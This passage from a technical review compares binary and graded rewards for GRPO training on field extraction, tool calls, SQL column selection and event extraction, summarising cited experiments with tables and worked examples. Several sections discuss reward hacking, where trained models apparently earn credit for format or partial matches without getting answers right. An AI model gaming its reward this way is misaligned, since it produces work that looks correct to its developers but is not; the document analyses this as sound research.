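| Composite plus an expert rubric | 43.9–44.6% | 73.62–74.00% |

The composite produced differences in more than six times as many groups as the binary reward, and the model trained on it did better. But it did no better than searching with the original question, which already put the answer in the top three for 71.91 per cent of questions. Adding the rubric, a model's grades on criteria taken from experts, hardly changed the share of groups with differences but improved the result by about two points. Bansal and colleagues conclude that GRPO can learn only if the reward produces differences, and that the reward's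 content determines what the model learns.

They explain the value of a graded reward mainly by its ability to rank failed rewrites, but their figures suggest that most of the extra reward differences come from ranking successful ones. They report that 18.34 per cent of groups scored zero throughout under the binary reward. If this describes the same groups, about 75 per cent of groups were uniform because every rewrite succeeded. The retrieval composite cannot rank complete failures either, since it multiplies everything by a term that is zero when no retrieved passage contains the answer. The measurement is therefore weak evidence for near-miss credit, which is meant to separate failures.

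### Wrong fields in good records

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a rollout names the wrong armed group, that name therefore gets the same advantage as the correct fields around it. Other rollouts can correct this if they name a different armed group.

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that when several rollouts begin with identical text, GRPO in effect scores that text with the average of their rewards. This happens because the model has chosen the same tokens in the same context, so the rollouts' contributions to the update add up. Once a rollout has diverged from all the others, its remaining tokens are scored with its own reward. The proof assumes that each token counts equally in the update, as in DAPO, and that the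 model makes one update per batch.

Suppose four records for the Helmand release all begin with "Helmand, airstrike" and end with the correct value of zero for captured. They differ in the group and the number killed, whose gold values are Taliban and 2.

| Group | Killed | Score | Advantage of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taliban | 2 | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| Taliban | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Haqqani | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
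| Haqqani | 1 | 0.6 | −1.41 |

The two Taliban records average 0.9 and the two Haqqani records 0.7, while the whole group of records averages 0.8. "Taliban" therefore has an effective advantage of +0.71 and "Haqqani" −0.71. The scorer gave only one number per record, but comparing the records is enough to identify the better answer. The records' shared beginning averages 0.8, the same as the whole group, so its net advantage is zero.

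The correction works less well in a small group where errors in different fields happen to be correlated. If the two Haqqani records had every other field right and the two Taliban records had both numbers wrong, "Haqqani" would have a positive advantage and "Taliban" a negative one. Over many groups, such coincidences should average out, unless naming the wrong organization regularly leads the model to better values in the later fields.

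An error that every record in the group shares also goes uncorrected, as in the earlier example of three faulty records and a line of prose.

Reasoning before the record causes another problem by removing the direct comparison in the example above. If the model writes a different explanation in each rollout, no two rollouts have the same text before the group name, so every field keeps the score of its whole record. The model can still learn from many such cases that "Taliban" tends to score higher.

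Sullivan and Koller found that at least two rollouts began with the same words in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six rollouts on mathematics problems. A few shared opening words are enough to count, so this does not show that rollouts would still match when they reached a particular field. The amount of shared text also grew during training.

Averaging rewards over outputs that share a beginning can make the start of a good answer less likely. In one of their examples, three outputs begin the same way and score 1, 0 and 0, while three others score 0.5 each. The first three average 0.33, below the average of 0.42 for all six, so GRPO makes the opening of the best answer less likely.

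They tested a stronger version of this problem with a small model that made four left-or-right choices. In one setting, a single path earned 1, all other paths with the same first choice earned −1, and every path with the opposite first choice earned 0.7. Averaged over five runs, the model trained with GRPO took the best path 0 per cent of the time in the last 50 training steps, even though it had found that path earlier. A modified method that divides the push on each shared token by the number of rollouts sharing it raised this to 75 per cent. The guaranteed 0.7 resembles partial credit for a cautious record, such as one that leaves a difficult list empty.

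### Scoring each field separately

A more direct solution is to compare the rollouts field by field and apply each result only to the tokens of that field. In the table above, the record with the wrong group and the right number killed would then get a negative push on "Haqqani" and a positive one on "2".

In *P2TPO*, Zu, Yang and colleagues (2026) assign credit to each element of a page when training models that transcribe whole pages. They observe that one output can get a formula right and omit a table while another does the reverse, and that a single score for the page can hide the difference. Their method matches each paragraph, formula and table with the reference, compares its quality across the rollouts, and applies the resulting training signal to the tokens that produced that element. If an output omits an element, there are no such tokens, so the method applies the signal to tokens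 at the nearest boundary. When every rollout handles an element equally badly, all of them get a negative signal, so a uniform failure still affects training.

The method combines these local advantages with the usual score for the whole page. On the main benchmark, the starting model scored 92.17, GRPO brought it to 92.25 and P2TPO to 93.12, averaged over five training runs. On FinixDocBench, a second benchmark, they scored 65.30, 69.36 and 70.92. P2TPO had a higher average on all 13 test sets than GRPO and three other methods that give each output a single advantage. Still, GRPO achieved much of the improvement on FinixDocBench while spreading its credit over the whole page. *Credit the Right Box* (2026) uses a similar idea for JSON lists of objects in images, adding credit for each predicted object to the tokens that describe it.

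Local credit still depends on how the scorer compares values. If it uses edit similarity, "Paktika" still scores 0.86 when the correct answer is Paktia. GRPO compares rollouts within the field, so it reinforces the wrong province whenever the other rollouts average less than 0.86 on that field.

### When a sum hides what the model earned

Many extraction rewards add up separate scores, for example for format and content, before GRPO compares the rollouts. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* how this loses information. With two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards, total scores of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2 all give advantages of −1 and +1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. (The paper prints 0.71 instead of 1 because it uses the sample standard deviation.) A rollout that earns both rewards when the other earns neither is therefore reinforced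 no more strongly than one that earns a single extra reward.

GDPO normalises each reward across the group before adding the rewards together. For total scores of 0 and 2, both rewards contribute, so the advantages become −2 and +2, while for scores of 0 and 1 they stay at −1 and +1. GDPO then normalises the advantages over the whole training batch to keep their scale steady.

Liu, Dong and colleagues also give an example where they say GDPO preserves a difference that GRPO loses. Three rollouts each total 1, the first two by earning one reward and the third by earning the other, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. GDPO's separate advantages for each reward are not zero, but with equal weights they cancel exactly when added, so all three rollouts still end up with an advantage of zero.

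With three or more rewards, GDPO can give different advantages to records with the same total reward, but the difference is not always useful. Suppose four records each have one field wrong and score 0.8. One has the wrong province, one the wrong event type, and two the wrong group. Treating each field as a separate reward gives advantages of −0.15, −0.15, +0.15 and +0.15. The update favours the two records with the wrong group because more rollouts share that error, even if the designer cares most about the group.

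GDPO also gives every token in a rollout the same combined advantage, so credit can still reach a wrong field. Its measured benefits vary. In five runs on a task that involved calling software tools, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an average accuracy of 32.81 per cent with GDPO and 30.18 per cent with GRPO, and its output was correctly formatted 80.66 per cent of the time with GDPO and 76.33 per cent with GRPO. In the page-transcription experiments of Zu and colleagues, however, GDPO scored 92.31 on the main benchmark, almost the same as GRPO's 92.25, and did worse on several others.

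Liu, Dong and colleagues also tried GRPO on the tool-calling task without dividing by the standard deviation, which is how Dr. GRPO computes advantages. Accuracy was 29.26 per cent, but none of the outputs had the correct format. Computing advantages this way therefore has its own risks when a reward combines several parts.

An easy part of a reward can dominate training even if it carries little weight. Liu, Dong and colleagues rewarded models for answering mathematics problems correctly and for staying within a length limit. Within about 100 steps, a smaller model learned to keep its answers short, while its accuracy dropped at first. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a larger model exceeded the limit. Under GRPO, one likely reason is the cancellation described above, since the weight has no effect in groups that differ only in length. This doesn't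 explain the result under GDPO, which applies the weights after normalising each reward. For that, Liu, Dong and colleagues point to the difference in difficulty between the two goals.

Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one worked better. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, the larger model's accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent with GDPO, but the share of overlong answers also rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. An extraction reward could similarly give points for brevity or tidy formatting only when the values are right.

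### Filtering and weighting

The two simpler methods in Strick van Linschoten's second post use the scores directly, without comparing rollouts for the same document. The table applies them to his four sample records. GRPO would not compare these records because they come from different releases, so the last column shows the advantages the scores would have if they came from one group.

| Score | Filter at 0.8 | Weight equal to score | Softmax weight | Advantage in one GRPO group |
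|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | keep | 1.00 | 0.35 | +1.07 |
| 0.8 | keep | 0.80 | 0.29 | +0.53 |
| 0.6 | drop | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 0 | drop | 0 | 0.13 | −1.60 |

A filter with a cut-off of 0.8 keeps the record that has four of five fields right, and fine-tuning then trains the model on the whole record, giving the wrong field the same weight as the others. In this example that does no harm, because the model only spelled "paktya" as "paktia". But the filter would also keep a record whose one error was naming the wrong armed group. Raising the cut-off to 1.0 would exclude both records.

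When the weight equals the score, halving the credit for an error halves its influence. This isn't always true in GRPO. Softmax weighting divides each score by a setting called the temperature, then takes the exponential. The exponential of zero is 1, so even a record that scores zero keeps some weight, and the temperature controls how much. At a temperature of 0.1, the four weights are about 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.00004, so the record that scores zero has almost no influence.

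The softmax weights always sum to one, so the method can train the model on a batch even when no record in it is worth imitating. If all four records scored zero, each would have a weight of 0.25, and the model would learn to imitate them all. Weighting by score, filtering and GRPO would each give these records zero weight.

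## Experiments with tool calls, database queries and code

A language model uses software tools by writing tool calls. Each call names a function, such as one that books a flight, and gives values for the function's arguments, such as the date and destination. A call is a small record with named fields, so it can be partly right. A program runs the call exactly as written, so one wrong value can book the wrong flight.

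Tool calls are a close test of partial credit across fields. None of the experiments below tests near-miss credit, which rewards a value that only resembles the right one. Two teams working on tool calls in spring 2025 reached opposite conclusions about partial credit.

### Tool-N1: binary reward did better

*Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on nearly 70,000 examples from two synthetic collections of tool calls, xLAM and ToolACE. The binary reward is 1 if the model puts its reasoning and its call in the required format and the function name and every argument match the gold call. Argument order doesn't matter.

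They compared this reward with two graded versions. One gives 0.2 for the right format even if the call is wrong, and the other adds another 0.2 for the right function name. They also tried a binary reward that did not require the reasoning format. The table shows the percentage of correct calls on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool use. They used only its single-turn requests.

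| Reward | Synthetic requests | Real requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 89.25 | 80.38 | 84.82 |
| 0.2 for format | 87.83 | 79.64 | 83.74 |
| 0.2 for format, 0.2 for function name | 88.54 | 76.61 | 82.58 |
| Binary, reasoning format not required | 87.63 | 76.24 | 81.94 |

Credit for format lowered the average by 1.1 points, and credit for the function name lowered it by another 1.2. The name credit lowered accuracy on real requests by 3 points but raised it slightly on synthetic ones. Dropping the required reasoning format lowered the average by more than both kinds of partial credit together. The table gives one score per reward and doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

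Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to reward hacking, in which a model gains reward without doing what the designer wanted. They suggest that partial credit may lead the model to focus on formatting or partial matches instead of getting the whole call right. They infer this from the accuracy scores. They could have measured it by counting how often each model wrote the right function name with wrong arguments, and checking whether such calls became more common under the graded rewards.

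A simpler explanation is that, as with the faulty Helmand records, partial credit weakens the training signal against a wrong answer when the same group contains a right one. This alone could make the model learn the arguments more slowly, even if it found no exploit. DeepCoder's developers also chose binary reward for their coding model because they feared reward hacking, but a coding experiment found no significant difference in hacking between rewarding each test passed and rewarding only a pass on all of them.

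### ToolRL: finer credit did better

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, trained smaller models on 4,000 examples, with four attempts per example. Half the examples came from ToolACE and a quarter from xLAM. The rest came from a collection called Hammer, with the names of functions and arguments replaced at random so that the model had to read their descriptions. The reward is

$$R = \text{format} + 6 \times \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} - 3$$

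The format term is 1 or 0. A single call with five arguments can earn seven points: one for the function name, one for the set of argument names, and one for each value that equals the gold value. If only some of the argument names are right, the model gets a fraction of that point.

Qian and colleagues then made the reward coarser in three steps. The table shows overall accuracy on a later version of BFCL, which also tests longer conversations and requests that no available tool can handle.

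| What earns credit, besides format | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.41 | 33.04 | 22.09 |
| Each value, and partly right sets of names | 46.20 | 52.98 | 44.10 |
| Each value, and fully right sets of names | 40.71 | 52.06 | 39.82 |
| Function names, and each complete set of arguments | 37.65 | 51.36 | 38.62 |
| Only a fully correct answer | 36.72 | 51.40 | 35.95 |

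The most fine-grained reward beat the coarsest by 9.5 points for the smallest model, 1.6 for the larger Qwen model and 8.2 for the Llama model. As with Tool-N1, each combination has one score.

Finer rewards improved different skills in different models, which the overall scores do not show. On synthetic single-turn calls, the smallest model scored almost the same with the finest reward (77.96 per cent) as with the coarsest (76.44). But when no available tool was suitable, it correctly made no call 56.44 per cent of the time with the finest reward and only 12.24 per cent with the coarsest. It is unclear why finer credit helped so much here, because Qian and colleagues had not explicitly trained the models for this, and by their formulas every version of the reward gives a needless call the minimum for content. The Llama model improved at the calls themselves, getting 74.38 per cent right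 on synthetic requests with the finest reward and 52.00 with the coarsest, but there was almost no difference in how often it correctly made no call.

Another of their experiments agrees better with Tool-N1. They reduced the range of the content score from 6 points to 2 but kept 1 point for format, so format counted for a third of the total range instead of a seventh. Accuracy fell from 46.20 to 39.47 per cent for the smallest model, from 52.98 to 51.76 for the larger Qwen model, and from 44.10 to 42.47 for the Llama model. Rewarding the length of the model's reasoning was worse for the smallest model, whose accuracy fell to 33.23 per cent.

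### How far the two results conflict

The two papers use "fine-grained" to describe different rewards. Suppose a model has to record the Helmand airstrike by calling a function with five arguments: province, event type, group, number killed and number captured. The table shows what four possible calls would earn if the output is in the right format. It rescales the ToolRL rewards from 0 to 1, which does not change the advantages in GRPO.

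| Call | Tool-N1, binary | Tool-N1, format and name credit | ToolRL, finest | ToolRL, coarsest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right function, three of five values right | 0 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Right function, all values wrong | 0 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Wrong function, all values right | 0 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.14 |

The graded reward that did worse in the Tool-N1 experiment gives the same score for three right values as for none. ToolRL's finest reward gives nearly twice as much for three as for none, so it can teach the model to get individual arguments right. Zhang and colleagues did not test credit for each argument. Even the coarsest reward that Qian and colleagues tested gives credit for format, so none of theirs was purely binary. That reward is closest to the Tool-N1 version that gives 0.2 for format.

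So the two papers' results are compatible, although their general advice is not. Credit for format and the function name could slightly harm a model with 7 billion parameters, while credit for each argument could help smaller ones. The experiments also differ in the amount of training data and in what the tests cover, so we cannot tell from them whether binary reward or credit for each argument is better for a given model.

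### A direct comparison on one model

In *MATCH*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) made that comparison by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model used for Tool-N1, on ToolRL's 4,000 examples, once with a binary reward and once with ToolRL's reward. They also designed a third reward to fix the problem in the last row of the table above, where a call to the wrong function earns 0.88 because its arguments are right.

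Their reward scores a call in three steps, and each step counts only if the earlier ones are fully correct. The right function name earns 0.4, the right set of argument names earns another 0.3, and a fully correct set of values earns the last 0.3. There is also a small term for format. A call with the right function and argument names earns 0.7 whether three of its five values are right or none are, so this reward scores values more coarsely than ToolRL's does.

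The table gives accuracy on BFCL and on API-Bank, a test based on conversations that require tools. The last two columns show results from training in which each pass through the data used only examples close to the model's current average difficulty and some harder ones.

| Reward | API-Bank, all examples | BFCL, all examples | API-Bank, selected examples | BFCL, selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
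| Binary | 60.47 | 53.91 | 64.82 | 57.38 |
| ToolRL | 64.32 | 57.73 | 65.33 | 60.05 |
| Gated | 66.67 | 59.62 | 72.19 | 62.87 |

With all the examples, binary reward scored almost 4 points lower than ToolRL's reward on both tests, so model size can't fully explain the disagreement in 2025. The amount of data may be part of the reason, because Zhang and colleagues trained on about 17 times as many examples. The MATCH paper also lists a "Tool-N1" baseline, but its scores are identical to the paper's own binary run, so it doesn't count as a second test of binary reward.

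Selecting examples reduced the gap between binary reward and ToolRL's reward from 3.9 points to 0.5 on API-Bank, and from 3.8 to 2.7 on BFCL. This fits the theory that binary reward is weak mainly because many groups contain only failures, since training on examples the model can sometimes solve produces fewer such groups.

The advantage of the gated reward is less certain. API-Bank appears to have 597 test questions, judging from the reported percentages, so the gated reward's lead of 2.35 points over ToolRL's reward with all examples amounts to 14 questions. Its score on selected examples ranged from 69.32 to 72.50 when only its weights were changed. The two rewards also differ in more than the gate, since one gives credit for individual values and the other does not. A fair test of the gate would add it to ToolRL's reward and change nothing else.

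A further experiment with selected examples suggests that these tests depend heavily on choosing the right function and arguments. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained one model with credit for the function name alone, and it scored 64.15 per cent on API-Bank, almost the same as with binary reward. Adding credit for argument names raised the score to 69.51 per cent, so a reward that ignored the values worked better than one that required every value to be right. Perhaps the model already filled in most values correctly once it had chosen the right function and arguments. This gain may not carry over to structured extraction, where the schema usually supplies the field names and the main task is finding the values.

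### The value of a name bonus

In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) found that credit for function names helped, whereas it did harm in the Tool-N1 experiment. They trained models to complete tasks that required several calls, using 20 working test services such as a bank, a calendar and a shop. The calls changed the state of the service, so an early mistake could affect later steps.

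Their reward gives up to 0.5 for valid calls, 0.5 for covering the required steps in order, 0.2 for using function names that appear in the gold answer, and 0.1 for right argument values. It subtracts points for too many calls. The credit for covering a step requires the right argument names but not the right values. A series of calls that runs without error but has every value wrong could therefore earn 1.2 out of 1.3.

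To test each part, they retrained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, with that part removed. They report that the name bonus accounted for about 9 points, but this is the sum of the changes on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before training | Full reward | Without name bonus | Without value credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, multi-turn tasks | 18.8 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 30.6 |
| τ²-bench, customer service | 25.0 | 28.6 | 27.8 | 24.5 |
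| T-Eval, separate tool-use skills | 76.7 | 78.2 | 75.8 | 77.6 |

Removing the name bonus lowers the average score by about 3 points, and most of that loss comes from one benchmark, where the score falls by 6.0 points. When Abdelaziz and colleagues instead generated the training conversations with a different model, the score on the same benchmark fell by 6.4 points, and they describe the results of that change as within noise. By the same standard, the effect of the name bonus could also be noise.

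Still, the bonus might plausibly help here and hurt Tool-N1 because the two models started with different abilities. In early trials, Abdelaziz and colleagues saw their model learn to write valid calls well before it could reliably choose the right tools, so completed steps gave too little training signal. Before training, it solved fewer than a fifth of the multi-turn tasks. Tool-N1's model already got most single-turn requests right before training, so credit for choosing the function was less necessary.

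### A comparison nobody reported

Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, had the means to compare binary and graded reward on a larger scale. They trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on three collections of tool calls and a mixture of them. Their reward is

$$R = \max(0,\; 0.2f + 0.3n + 0.5a - 0.1e)$$

Here f is 1 if the output parses, n is the share of gold calls matched by function name, a is the average share of correct arguments in the matched calls, and e is the number of extra calls. An output that does not parse gets a reward of 0, and invented arguments reduce a. For the Helmand airstrike, a call to the right function would get 0.8 with three of five values correct and 0.5 with none correct. The main test counts both as wrong because it requires every call to match exactly.

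Their code also supports a binary reward like Tool-N1's, but they report results only for the graded one, so the study doesn't show which reward is better. It does compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. When the training and test examples came from the same collection, supervised fine-tuning did best in 15 of 18 cases. When they came from different collections, GRPO did best in 29 of 54 cases, but on average it beat supervised fine-tuning by less than a point. For a developer who already has good gold records, the choice between these methods could matter as much as the choice of reward.

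GRPO can also produce very different results with the same reward and data. Laskar and colleagues trained all six models on ToolACE and tested them on xLAM. The 4-billion-parameter model fell from 76.6 per cent before training to 41.4 after, while the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 75.3 to 77.3. The largest model fell from 78.3 to 57.0. More than half of the ToolACE examples require no tool call, and the reward gives full marks for making none, so some models may have learned to skip calls they should have made, though that would not explain why others improved. With changes this large, it is risky to draw conclusions from a difference of one or two points between single runs with different rewards.

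### Choosing columns for a database query

Researchers have also tested partial credit on models that translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. In *ACE-SQL*, Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to first select the database columns it needs and then write a query using only those columns. The selection is a list, so it can be partly right.

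They compared two rewards for column selection. The all-or-nothing reward gives credit only if the selected columns exactly match a target set, which is the set that appears most often in the model's own successful queries for that question. The graded reward gives credit for covering any set of columns that has led to a correct query, and deducts credit only for columns that appear in none of those sets.

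| Stage | Accuracy with a separate query writer | Accuracy of the full system |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 61.5 | 63.6 |
| After reinforcement learning, all-or-nothing selection | 64.2 | 65.3 |
| After reinforcement learning, graded selection | 62.3 | 62.1 |

The first column of results gives the score when a different model writes the queries from the selections. All-or-nothing reward raised this score by 2.7 points, and graded reward raised it by 0.8. With graded reward, the full system scored 1.5 points lower than before reinforcement learning, a loss of about 23 correct answers on the 1,534-question test.

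Chen, Jian and colleagues suggest, as a possible reason, that the graded reward may have encouraged reward hacking through selections that look reasonable but leave something out. An omission is especially harmful in this task because the model cannot use a column that the first step removed.

They also give an explanation that does not involve hacking. The same model handles selection and query writing, and the reward for writing queries is all-or-nothing. A graded reward for selection produces differences in more groups, so its updates could be larger and more frequent and could displace what the model knows about writing queries. If this is the cause, partial credit did harm by upsetting the balance between two tasks, and a single-task extractor would not have the same problem. The rewards being compared also differ in their target as well as in the amount of credit they give, since only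 one favours the most common successful set.

The setup of this experiment favored all-or-nothing reward. Chen, Jian and colleagues trained only on questions for which the model had written between 2 and 14 correct queries in 16 attempts, which excluded questions it always failed. The target was also a set of columns that the model had already used successfully. When they replaced it with the columns in the gold query, training became less stable and the final score was 0.6 points lower. Many correct queries use different columns from the gold query, so requiring an exact match with the gold columns can reject a selection that works.

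### When binary reward made a model worse

*Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that handles customer requests for a simulated shop. To exchange an item, for example, the agent has to find the customer, the order and the replacement before it changes the database. A program then checks whether the database fields have the right values. The task is therefore similar to filling in a record, except that it takes several steps.

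Zhou, Jiang and colleagues tested three rewards on Qwen3-14B, with five random seeds. The binary reward gives credit only for a fully successful conversation. The graded reward depends on how much progress the agent made on the database fields, and the third reward rounds the graded one to 0, 0.5 or 1. For each seed, they trained the model with each reward on the same batch of conversations, so differences in the training data could not affect the result.

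| Reward | Average score | Change from the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 | |
| Binary | 0.484 | −0.038 |
| Graded | 0.563 | +0.041 |
| Three levels | 0.560 | +0.038 |

Binary reward left the model worse than before training in four of the five seeds. Scores were 0.079 higher with graded reward than with binary reward, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.009 to 0.149. The score in the table gives partial credit, which could favour the graded reward, but the rate of fully successful conversations was also 5.2 percentage points higher with graded reward.

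The three-level reward kept 96 per cent of the graded reward's advantage over the binary reward. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from rewards that differ between attempts when all of them fail, and that precise scores add little. If the same is true of extraction, a designer could give every partly right record the same middle score instead of using a detailed scale.

The reason binary reward did harm, instead of teaching the model nothing, is less obvious. The training procedure may have scaled every update to the same size. Under binary reward, the few groups with both successes and failures would then have determined a full-sized change to the model. The experiment covers only one policy update, so the model might have recovered in a longer run with binary reward.

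Zhou and colleagues also tried giving the graded credit only to the steps at which the database changed. The average score fell to 0.510, about the same as when random steps got the credit. In 98 per cent of conversations, all the visible progress came from a single final change, although success required five to eight tool calls. The earlier lookups got no credit even though the final change depended on them. By contrast, credit for separate parts of a page helped in the transcription experiments of Zu and colleagues, where each part had its own text and score. Both situations arise when an extractor reasons before it writes a record, because a scorer can check the fields but not the reasoning that led to them.

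### What separates the results

The benefit of partial credit seems to depend most on how often the model can already earn a binary reward. In the ToolRL experiments, the two models that gained 8 to 10 points from the finest reward started with 16 and 17 per cent accuracy on synthetic single-turn calls, while the model that gained only 1.6 points started with 43 per cent. The Tool-N1 model, which did better with binary reward, started at 74 or 86 per cent on similar requests (the paper gives two baseline figures). Binary reward also worked well for Chen, Jian and colleagues, who removed the questions that their model always failed. In the MATCH experiments, choosing examples of suitable difficulty almost closed the gap between binary reward and ToolRL's reward on one of the two tests.

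Starting accuracy does not explain all the differences in results. The MATCH experiments used the same model as Tool-N1, yet binary reward did worse than partial credit. MATCH had 4,000 training examples, compared with 70,000 for Tool-N1, so groups of attempts that gave no training signal were a more serious loss. The MATCH experiments also used only four attempts per example, which made it more likely that all of them would fail.

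What earns the credit also matters. The graded rewards in the Tool-N1 experiment give credit for the format and the function name, which a model can get right without finding any arguments. In ACE-SQL, a selection with most of the right columns may be useless if it omits one that the query needs. ToolRL's most fine-grained reward gives credit for each correct argument, which is closer to a press-release scorer that gives credit for each correct field. The name bonus of Abdelaziz and colleagues is a partial exception, but its effect was no larger than that of using a different model to generate the data.

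When full success is rare, the evidence for partial credit is somewhat stronger than the evidence against it. Zhou and colleagues used five seeds, and two of the three ToolRL models showed large differences. The results in favour of binary reward are smaller and come from single reported scores. Both papers that blame reward hacking infer it from lower accuracy. A better test would train the same model from a weak start and from a strong one, comparing binary reward with credit for each argument in both cases, as Clay and colleagues did with rewards for their film quotation.

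## Experiments with extracted events, entities and blank fields

Few researchers have varied the reward while training a model on extraction itself. The most detailed comparison of rewards is in *EAGER*, from September 2026, which trains a model to extract events. Each event has a trigger, which is the word that expresses it, such as "detained". It also has arguments, which are the people, places and things involved, each with a role. The model, GoLLIE-7B, was already specialised in extraction. It reads a text and definitions of possible event types, then writes its answer as Python code. The researchers trained it on seven datasets at once, covering news, cybersecurity, drug side effects and molecular biology.

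### Six rewards for one task

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Format | 1 if the output parses, otherwise 0 |
| Accuracy | mean of six F1 scores |
| Grounding | average of two shares: triggers and arguments that appear word for word in the text |
| Over-generation | max(0, 1 − x/g), where x is the number of events and arguments beyond the gold counts and g is the number in the gold |
| Coverage | average of min(1, events given / gold events) and min(1, arguments given / gold arguments) |
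| Span precision | overlap in words with the gold argument, less a deduction for excess length |

Four of the F1 scores measure whether the model finds the triggers, names the event types, finds the arguments and assigns their roles. The other two repeat the argument scores but also require the right trigger. The researchers normalise each reward separately, as in GDPO, so they don't have to choose weights.

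Some of these rewards are weak measures of whether a record is right. The coverage formula counts arguments without checking them, so the right number of wrong arguments gets full marks. An empty record gets full marks on over-generation because its counts never exceed the gold counts. The grounding reward is more useful against misspellings, since "Kandhar" fails if the text has "Kandahar". But it would also reject "Paktia" if the text has "Paktya", so it doesn't suit fields that need a standard spelling.

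The span precision reward is the one that gives near-miss credit. It compares each predicted argument with the gold argument it most resembles. If J is the number of words they share divided by the number of words in either, the score is

$$s = \begin{cases} \max\left(0,\; J - \dfrac{\text{predicted length} - \text{gold length}}{\text{gold length}}\right) & \text{if the prediction contains the gold and more} \\ J & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

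Suppose the gold argument is "Haqqani network leader":

| Model's argument | Overlap J | Deduction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haqqani network leader | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| network leader | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Haqqani network facilitator | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| the Haqqani network leader | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| a senior Haqqani network leader | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0 |

A prediction loses more credit for adding a harmless "the" than for naming a facilitator instead of a leader. The deduction removes all credit once the prediction is about 62 per cent longer than the gold answer, so adding a word to a one-word argument always scores zero. Like token F1, the measure gives no credit for a misspelled word.

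The paper also describes the span reward as zero when no argument is too long. Taken literally, this rule favours the error the reward is supposed to discourage. A record with three exact arguments gets a span reward of 0, while a record with two exact arguments and "the Haqqani network leader" gets 0.81. In a group of four where three records are exact and the fourth has only this fault, the span reward gives the fourth +1.73 after normalisation and the accuracy reward gives it −1.73. The two cancel, so the model gets no signal to drop the extra word. The researchers' code may differ from this description.

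### What the added rewards changed

The researchers added each of the last four rewards in turn to a baseline that rewarded only accuracy and format. The main results come from runs that also used what they call Schema-Contrastive Advantage Estimation. Each training prompt defines the correct event type and ten distractors. Normally all rollouts in a group have the same distractors, but this method randomly selects a different set for each rollout. The choice is then harder in some rollouts than in others, so scores within a group differ more often and more groups provide a training signal. The table gives the mean of the six F1 scores, averaged over the seven datasets.

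| Rewards | Different distractors within a group | Same distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 27.36 | 23.56 |
| Adding coverage | 28.45 | |
| Adding grounding | 28.73 | |
| Adding over-generation | 28.78 | |
| Adding span precision | 28.99 | |
| All six | 30.79 | 22.54 |

The model scored 16.35 before training. With all six rewards, varying the distractors added 8.25 points, more than twice the combined gain from the four extra rewards. Without varied distractors, using all six rewards did worse than using accuracy and format alone, on six of the seven datasets. The researchers say that rewards cannot help when the outputs in a group are too similar. That explains a lack of progress but not a decline, since more rewards should produce more differences. The extra rewards may also have diluted the accuracy signal, because the method treats all six equally.

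Most of the 3.43-point gain from the extra rewards comes from M2E2, a news dataset, where the score rose from 30.22 to 46.09. The baseline run looks unusual there, because it ended below the untrained model's 32.14, while the same two rewards reached 43.46 when the distractors didn't change. The average gain on the other six datasets is only 1.4 points, and the score fell on two of them. The paper gives one score per setting, so we can't tell how much another training run would change the results.

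### Boundaries and missing arguments

The error counts show what the model learned more clearly than the averages do. The baseline's main fault was writing too much. The next table shows how the counts changed across the five runs with extra rewards.

| Error | Smallest change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Extra arguments | −2,086 | −3,917 |
| Extra roles | −1,988 | −3,600 |
| Right text, wrong role | −1,693 | −2,534 |
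| Text not in the source | −152 | −196 |
| Missing arguments | +430 | +2,422 |
| Missing roles | +222 | +1,080 |

Every run produced fewer false arguments and more missing ones. The grounding reward caused the largest rise in missing arguments, probably because a model can keep its share of verbatim text high by writing only high-confidence answers. The over-generation reward cut total errors the most, by 8,315. All six rewards together cut them by 6,639 and added 956 missing arguments. Which result is better depends on how much harm a false argument does compared with a missing one, and the error total doesn't account for this because it counts them equally.

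With the coverage reward, the model also wrote fewer extra arguments and omitted more, which is odd because that reward is meant to discourage omissions and has no penalty for extra arguments. This suggests that the baseline run produced unusually many arguments, and that some of the improvement in every row comes from comparison with that run.

Span boundary errors and parsing errors barely changed with any reward, so giving credit for overlapping text did not make the boundaries noticeably looser. But the overlap reward also deducts for extra words, and the accuracy reward still required exact arguments. A reward for overlap alone could have a different effect.

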